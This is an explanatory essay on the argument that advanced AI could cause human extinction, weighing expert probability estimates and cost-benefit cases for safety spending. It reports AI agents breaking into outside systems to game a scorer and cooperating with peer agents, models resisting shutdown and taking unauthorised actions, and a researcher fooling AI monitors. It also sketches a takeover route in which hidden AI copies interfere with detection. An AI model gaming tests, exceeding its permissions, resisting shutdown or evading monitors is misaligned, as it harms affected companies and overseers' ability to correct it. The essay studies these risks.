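The best-known argument is that an AI more capable than people could pursue aims nobody intended, take control to protect those aims, and let people die because its aims don't include keeping them alive. In 2026 AI agents attacked real companies to get better test scores, which supports the claim about unintended aims. Nobody has observed an AI trying to take power permanently. Killing everyone would also be physically very hard, although a RAND study couldn't rule it out.

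The argument has five premises:

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than people.
2. Some of this AI has aims its developers didn't intend.
3. Those aims give it a reason to gain power or resist correction.
4. It can succeed even if people try to stop it.
5. Nothing in its aims protects human survival.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the chance that all five hold is found by multiplying the probability of each, given the earlier ones. Someone who gives every premise a 90% chance should put the chance of all five at 59%, while someone who gives each 50% should put it at 3%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is among the more confident in these premises. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

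### Can AI become more capable than people?

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, but a company can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips.

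But AI may take much longer to surpass people at strategy than it did at Go, because it can't practise politics or war against itself as it can Go. Still, the premise only requires AI to be better than people at the skills that decide a conflict, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. An AI could have those skills and still be bad at many ordinary jobs.

### Where would unintended aims come from?

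Developers shape an AI's aims indirectly, by rewarding certain outputs. Training then strengthens whatever in the network produced those outputs. If a developer rewards code that passes tests, the AI may learn to aim for working code or just for passing the tests. Both aims lead to the same behaviour until the AI is given a test it can pass only by cheating.

This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. The agents found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the scorer. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their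 task, but joined it because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In July the company mostly blamed the setup, because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

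Claude Mythos 5 caused the most worrying of these incidents. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

In all these cases, though, the AI was trying to do well at its assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had other goals, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* notes that AIs generally don't try to influence the world beyond their task, and don't strategically cover up their mistakes. The July agents did try to hide their cheating from the scorer, but not from people.

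The incidents show that AI can pursue a score in ways its developers would forbid, but they don't show that it has lasting aims of its own. The difference between pursuing a score and having lasting aims may shrink as companies give AI longer tasks, because an AI working on a year-long project has to make plans that last a year.

### Were these just security failures?

Many security experts see AI loss-of-control incidents as a security problem. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits says they are generally security incidents and suggests that better security may be a more attainable starting point than alignment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.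 They are also reassured that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they don't consider controlling more capable agents a solved problem.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne said that a smart, motivated group of 10,000 agents will eventually find a way in.

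Poor security explains how the agents reached outside systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions. The July agents were easy to detect, but this is less reassuring because they weren't trying to fool people. Agents that were trying to might leave fewer traces.

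### Would it seek power?

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve after a shutdown. An AI can therefore have a reason to seek power without valuing it for its own sake. For example, an AI whose goal is high test scores has a reason to stop people from changing the test.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarises an experiment in which several leading models resisted shutdown to finish their tasks, some of them 89% of the time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that the agents of summer 2026 also worked together to acquire resources and internet access.

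However, the reasoning is strongest for AIs with unlimited goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday would gain little from taking over the world, and trying would probably make it miss the deadline. Developers can also train AI to accept correction. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, although it continued in most re-runs.

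The July agents also gave less priority to their own survival than this reasoning might suggest. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. A group whose members make sacrifices for a shared aim may be harder to stop than one whose members put their own survival first.

### Could it take control?

A takeover could begin inside an AI company. AI agents would secretly keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. The company would go on buying chips and training better models, which might join the hidden group. As the company and its customers handed more work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and eventually of systems that governments and armies depend on.

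Current models would find this very hard. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and companies can monitor much of a model's equivalent, its written reasoning.

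Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch such behaviour.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

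Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. If METR is right, these arguments add little to the case that risk is low, and the risk will rise as models become more capable, though it's hard to say when it will stop being low. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI might try to seize control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

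An AI attempting a takeover would also face people who have AIs of their own, perhaps nearly as capable. This is probably the best reason to expect the attempt to fail. But the defence works only if those AIs don't side with the one attempting the takeover. In July, OpenAI's agents cooperated readily even though they ran on different models.

### Could it kill everyone?

Even an AI that had defeated every government would find it hard to kill every person. In 2025, three RAND researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explains their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers examined three means an AI could use and asked whether it could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

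**Nuclear weapons** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People are too spread out to target, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The explosions would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

**Pathogens** could plausibly cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. It would have to kill more than 99.99995% to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

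Ordinary **climate change** would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. An AI would have to arrange the production of these gases without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to cause, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

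The most doubtful condition is that the AI must aim at extinction. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, often by taking over their land, and an AI-run industry that kept expanding could do the same to people. An industry of that size would take time to build, so RAND's findings count most against sudden extinction by an AI only slightly more capable than people, and much less against extinction by an AI that already runs the world's factories.

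### Would its aims protect people?

People need food, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to preserve these conditions, and it has a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off or build a rival. MIRI therefore considers superintelligence with the wrong goals lethally dangerous.

On the other hand, a very powerful AI might need only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. AI learns from human writing, and developers train it to be helpful, so it might care about people at least slightly, which could be enough for it to spare them.

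The July agents' willingness to help one another suggests that AI can develop a kind of concern for others without anyone intending it. But the help they gave other agents harmed Hugging Face. An AI that cared slightly about people might also express that concern in some way other than keeping them alive and free. Sparing them would hinder it most during the takeover, when they could still fight back and it had only Earth's resources to use.

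### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies that keep human managers lose customers to those that don't, and armies that wait for human decisions lose to faster ones. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of from workers. People then lose much of their power to resist, because nobody needs them to work or fight. If AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, many might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

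People hand over power to AI voluntarily here, so Premise 3 isn't needed. Each handover can make sense on its own, because anyone who refuses falls behind.

A slow decline would give people time to notice and respond. Pensioners already live on savings and public support without working, and a rich AI economy could afford to support everyone. But pensioners rely on courts and governments run by people, and it's unclear who would enforce people's rights if AI ran those too. Even then, powerlessness wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction. Many people have survived under rulers who cared little about them, although those rulers usually needed their labour.

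### Misuse and war

An obedient AI could also contribute to extinction if someone used it to kill. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that making biological weapons requires practical skills that are hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive.

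People who misuse AI, for example to make a pathogen, are much more likely to cause a catastrophe than human extinction. Few groups want everyone dead, and by RAND's reasoning even an extremely deadly pandemic would probably leave survivors. But misuse could happen sooner than an AI takeover because it doesn't require an AI that can outwit humanity.

War could kill on a larger scale even if no one wanted extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes how AI could speed up weapons development and make rivalry between great powers seem all-or-nothing. AI could also lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, or to automated systems that miscalculate and escalate a conflict.

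### How soon could deaths follow?

The routes need different levels of AI and would take different amounts of time. The times below are rough guesses.

| Route | AI required | Time until extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Better than people at strategy, hacking and AI research, but perhaps not at everything | Months to decades after people lose control |
| Gradual loss of influence | Cheaper and better than people at most work | Decades or longer |
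| Misuse or war | Very strong in one field, such as biology or weapons design | Months to years after an attack, possibly with people still in control of AI |

The July incident showed that an AI can have unintended aims without being superintelligent. But it would probably need to be superintelligent to defeat all of humanity, unless people had already handed over so much control that a less capable AI could do it.

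An AI that took control might not kill anyone for years, because it would soon stop working without the people who run power stations, mines and chip factories. Suppose AI takes control in 2029, but robots can't run those industries until 2037. People might then live for eight years without being able to correct the AI, and perhaps without knowing that they had lost control. The wait would be shorter if a superintelligence could design and build robots quickly. An AI that didn't care about its own survival, like some of the July agents, might not wait at all.

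People could therefore lose control of AI within ten years without going extinct in that time. But in this example, they would have to prevent the later deaths before 2029, while they could still correct the AI.

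## How likely is extinction within the next ten years?

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of extinction within ten years, and informed estimates range from about one in a million to more than 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the best-known high estimate, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The newest expert panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 2% or less, even if AI advances rapidly. Many other estimates are for a different event, such as AI taking control, or for a much longer period.

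### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post on X, which claimed that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he argued the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also argued that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

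Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, gave his own estimate, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that AI could cause "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability, and something that "could" happen may still be very unlikely.

Others soon reported Hubinger's estimate with a shorter deadline. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave his figure as over 10% "this decade", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030.

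In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure of about 50% for the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, though he claims no precision (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he doesn't say when the deaths would happen, so his figure isn't an estimate for the next ten years.

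Paul Christiano told Patel in November that the risk of an AI takeover within one year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would be built within a year at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that, once built, it would have a well over 30% chance of taking control that year.

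People could survive a takeover, so it is not the same as extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Christiano as writing in September that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die". That wording allows for survivors, and he didn't say how likely such an outcome was. Turning his numbers into an extinction estimate therefore requires a further guess.

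### What forecasters and researchers have said

The largest attempt to forecast extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that superforecasters and specialists made predictions, debated them and could earn money by persuading each other. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.02% for AI specialists and 0.0001% for superforecasters, a 200-fold difference.

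Few participants changed their minds. In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and concerned participants gave it 20%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel about a different event, AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures are 1% and 5%. Drawing a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives about 0.4% by the end of 2036 with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress. Extinction must be less likely than this.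 The risk might be concentrated in the years just after AI surpasses people, which would raise the ten-year figure, but not above the 5% given for 2050.

The tournament's AI specialists gave a 5% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2050 and 12% by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 panel gave 5% and 10% even when it assumed rapid progress. So four years of fast progress don't seem to have made experts more worried, although the two groups were made up of different people. The panel also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

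Two other sources are even less specific to the next ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Their estimates assumed that AI would outperform people at every task, but not by any particular date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average Metaculus estimate in March 2026 for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%.

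| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | Development doesn't slow | About 1 in 3 |
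| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills over a tenth of people within five years | By 2030; by 2100 | Slow progress | 0.08%; 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills over a tenth of people within five years | By 2030; by 2100 | Rapid progress | 1%; 10% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | None stated | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome | None stated | AI outperforms people at every task | At least 10%, according to 38% of them |
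| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2030; by 2100 | None stated | 0.02%; 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2030; by 2100 | None stated | 0.0001%; 0.38% |

### Why some informed people give very low figures

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate as 0% and matches it to a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". On this view, developers would have to deliberately build an AI that would try to get rid of people, and they have strong reasons not to. But the July attack came from agents whose developers hadn't intended them to attack anyone.

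The 2022 superforecasters gave low probabilities of extinction partly because they expected AGI to arrive late. Only about a fifth of them thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. This reason is now weaker, because the superforecasters on the 2026 panel have a median forecast of 2047 for AGI. Some panellists also expect smaller disasters to prompt safeguards before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. This assumes that the smaller disasters come first and that governments react in time.

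In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. He worries about a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He thinks companies could stop developing these agents while losing almost no revenue. That would be a good reason for a low estimate of extinction risk if companies were likely to stop, but Newport describes them as rushing ahead.

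Low estimates may also come from people who haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. But people who find those ideas unconvincing have little reason to keep reading about them, so the survey doesn't show that learning more would change their minds.

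### Building an estimate from the ways to survive

Most of these figures come without a calculation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, show how to build one by asking how humanity could survive. The three philosophers see four main routes:

1. Building extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard.
2. The world bans the research, although each country and company would gain by continuing.
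3. Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if every route fails. If $F_1$ to $F_4$ stand for the four failures, the probability is

$$P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2)\times P(F_4\mid F_1,F_2,F_3)$$

where the bar means "given that".

If each of the four routes to survival has a 50% chance of failing, the risk of extinction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a much lower figure requires great confidence in one or more of the routes. For example, someone who gives the first two routes together an 80% chance of saving humanity must still give the last two together at least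 a 75% chance to bring the risk down to 5%.

The calculation covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, so it doesn't give the risk of extinction within ten years. The long period matters most for the fourth route, because Cappelen and colleagues expect safety methods to fall behind AI's abilities from time to time. If such lapses had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the risk would be 63% over a thousand years but 1% over ten.

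### Adding a ten-year limit

With a deadline at the end of 2036, the first route succeeds even if dangerous AI arrives after that date. Extinction within the period also requires a fifth condition, that everyone dies before the deadline. The table uses invented numbers for three forecasters who differ only in their timelines. All three think that a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing, so if dangerous AI arrives in time, they put the chance of a takeover at one in eight.

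| Timeline | AI able to take over is ready by the end of 2036 | Takeover by then | Everyone dies by then, given a takeover | Extinction by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Middle | 40% | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Late | 15% | 1.9% | 20% | 0.4% |

Compared with the late forecaster, the early forecaster gives dangerous AI about five times the probability of arriving within ten years, but gives extinction in that period about eleven times the probability. The gap is wider for extinction because an earlier arrival also leaves more time for extinction to happen before the ten years end.

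The early forecaster would reach Hubinger's 10% if a ban, alignment and oversight each had about a 68% chance of failing. Those odds aren't extreme for someone who thinks nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence. The late forecaster would reach only 3% (15% × 20%) even if all three were certain to fail. Much of the disagreement about the next ten years is therefore about timelines, and arguing only about how dangerous superintelligence would be won't resolve it.

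### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI using past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because AI has never driven a species to extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is neither historical data nor a standard method for such estimates. Humanity's long survival suggests that natural disasters rarely threaten the whole species, but it isn't evidence about the risk from AI, which didn't exist for most of that time.

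Splitting the question into steps helps only if people account for how the steps depend on each other. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to make safe, so that each of the four routes fails 90% of the time, or easy, so that each fails 10% of the time. This person would give any single route a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying four such estimates gives a 6% chance that all four fail. But the person's beliefs imply a 33% chance, the average of 66% in the hard case and 0.01% in the easy case. The formula allows for this, because a failure of the first route is evidence of being in the hard case and should raise the estimates for the rest. People who fill in one number per route can easily forget to make that adjustment.

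The results also depend on how many routes to survival are counted. Adding a fifth route with a 50% chance of success would halve every estimate of the risk, so people can make the risk look as small as they like by adding more routes, unless they give each one a realistic probability.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was one in 30 million when people answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Experts are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have tested how much less. "Doom" also has no fixed meaning. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gives extinction a 10–20% chance, while *The Economics of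 p(doom)* lists his probability of doom as about 50%.

A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Participants also chose to take part, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on the Forecasting Research Institute's short-term questions, so their accuracy there is not a reason to prefer either group's estimates of extinction risk.

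Critics called Hubinger's statement fear marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Frightening claims can make a product sound powerful and lead to rules that keep smaller competitors out. Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, though, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity vested. There are also incentives to play down the risk. Coxon says executives voice more fear in private than to the press, and staff who believed the risk was high would find it harder to justify their jobs. We can't tell from any of these motives whether an estimate is right.

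### Should anyone act on them?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain, and have too little evidence behind them, to justify acting on them. But Irving thinks people will have to act despite this uncertainty, because he expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't know how worried to be about extinction from AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) mentions that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles, but he doesn't endorse it. He still agreed to advise a new AI safety institute, reasoning that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

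His reasoning depends on the risk being more than negligible, but not on a precise estimate. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the measure saves about 83 million lives in expectation, and if it is 1%, about 8 million. Either would justify a great deal of spending. If the risk is one in a million, the same measure saves about 830 lives, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

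## Should extinction risk count as a near-term problem?

Extinction risk from AI is near-term in the sense that it threatens people who are already alive, and also in the sense that some of the preparation has to start now. Whether the danger itself is coming soon depends on when transformative AI arrives. Even without counting future generations, ordinary government cost-benefit analysis supports spending money to reduce the risk, unless the achievable reduction is tiny. But considering only people alive today doesn't settle whether to slow AI down.

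### What each sense requires

Extinction will come soon only if dangerous AI arrives and everyone dies within about ten years. Informed estimates of that chance range from about one in a million to more than 10%, so people who agree on what "soon" means can still disagree about whether the problem deserves attention.

Extinction risk threatens people now alive if extinction could happen within their lifetimes. That is possible even under forecasts that transformative AI is decades away, but a decline that took two centuries would not threaten them.

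Whether people need to make decisions about extinction risk now depends partly on whether they know of anything useful to do. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng thought they didn't, and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. His argument is weaker now because researchers can study agents that have attacked real companies, though they may still be unable to prepare for much more capable ones.

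### How the two camps formed

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes how research on AI's effects on society came to be divided into "near-term" and "long-term" work. Near-term work dealt with problems such as privacy, biased algorithms, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons. Long-term work began with superintelligence and later included AI's effects on international security and the balance of power. In 2018 Seth Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". Some presentists thought the futurists were distracting people from real problems, while some futurists thought their own problems were far more important than any others.

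The argument became more public after ChatGPT came out. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. By then the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing extinction.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The answer to one question doesn't always determine the answers to the others.

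| Concern | AI involved | When the harm comes | How well understood | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program discriminates | Today's | Now | Well | Limited |
| Data collection permanently weakens privacy | Today's | Over decades | Poorly | Large |
| AI kills everyone | Much more advanced | Perhaps within ten years | Poorly | The largest possible |

If timelines are short, extinction could come before the full effects of today's data collection, yet people usually call extinction the long-term concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the labels lead researchers to neglect combinations like the one in the middle row.

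The labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni dismissed Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem already.

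Clearer labels wouldn't end the dispute, because the best-understood harms are rarely the most extreme, and money spent addressing one kind isn't available for the other. Cost-benefit analysis is one way to compare them.

### The case without future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from existing. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on longtermism, because it would justify extreme sacrifices. A government that accepted it might have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for a minuscule reduction in risk, and would lose most of its voters.

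They rely instead on the method governments already use for road safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

Suppose a programme in a country of 340 million people cuts the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, for example by removing a tenth of a 1% risk. It saves 340,000 lives in expectation, worth about $4.4 trillion at $13 million each. The table shows the results if the risk, the share removed or both are a thousand times smaller.

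| Risk of extinction | Share the programme removes | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 | 340 | $4.4 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 340 | $4.4 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.34 | $4.4 million |

A $400 billion programme is well worth its cost in the first row but not in the others, though a $1 billion research fund would still be worth it in the middle two. If the whole risk is one in a million, removing all of it is worth only $4.4 billion to this country.

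The date matters too, because US agencies discount future benefits, often by 3% or 7% a year. If the deaths would come in ten years, the $4.4 trillion shrinks to $3.3 trillion at 3% or $2.2 trillion at 7%. If they would come in thirty years, it shrinks to $1.8 trillion or $0.6 trillion. A danger thirty years away can still justify a lot of spending today under this method.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect the package to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Valuing a life at only $7 million and discounting at 7%, they put the benefit at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions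 they find more reasonable, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

Work on AI safety and governance makes up at most $10 billion of that cost. On the cautious assumptions, this work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) supports a much larger budget. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In an earlier draft, Jones pointed out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows how much people will pay to avoid dying, but lockdowns had a fairly clear effect on infections, while nobody knows how much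 spending $300 billion a year would reduce the risk from AI.

Other problems still matter under these calculations. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) calls reducing extinction risk "an overriding priority", because other efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But he doesn't think extinction is guaranteed, and those efforts still matter if humanity survives. Under cost-benefit analysis, a government should fund AI safety only until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

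### Guesses and tiny probabilities

One objection is that the inputs are guesses. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They think their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. For pandemics they can also point to history, since one as bad as Covid comes about once a century. AI has no such record, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative.

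A guess about the $10 billion of AI work would have to be very wrong to change the decision, because a one-in-65,000 reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify the spending. But a low threshold doesn't help if nobody knows whether a measure reduces the risk or increases it. A law that pushed AI development towards less careful companies could make extinction more likely, and then a higher estimate of the risk would be a reason to oppose the law.

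Another objection is that if the stakes are high enough, a tiny probability can justify anything. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Because Bostrom counted future generations, he valued cutting existential risk by one part in a hundred million at more than 100 million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was very uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

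The objection is much weaker if only living people count. The same cut then saves about 83 lives worldwide. Three or four of those are in the United States, and they are worth around $44 million. A government could sensibly spend that much without giving up anything important. But in practice it should probably ignore claims about reductions this small, since no one could distinguish them from zero.

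### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

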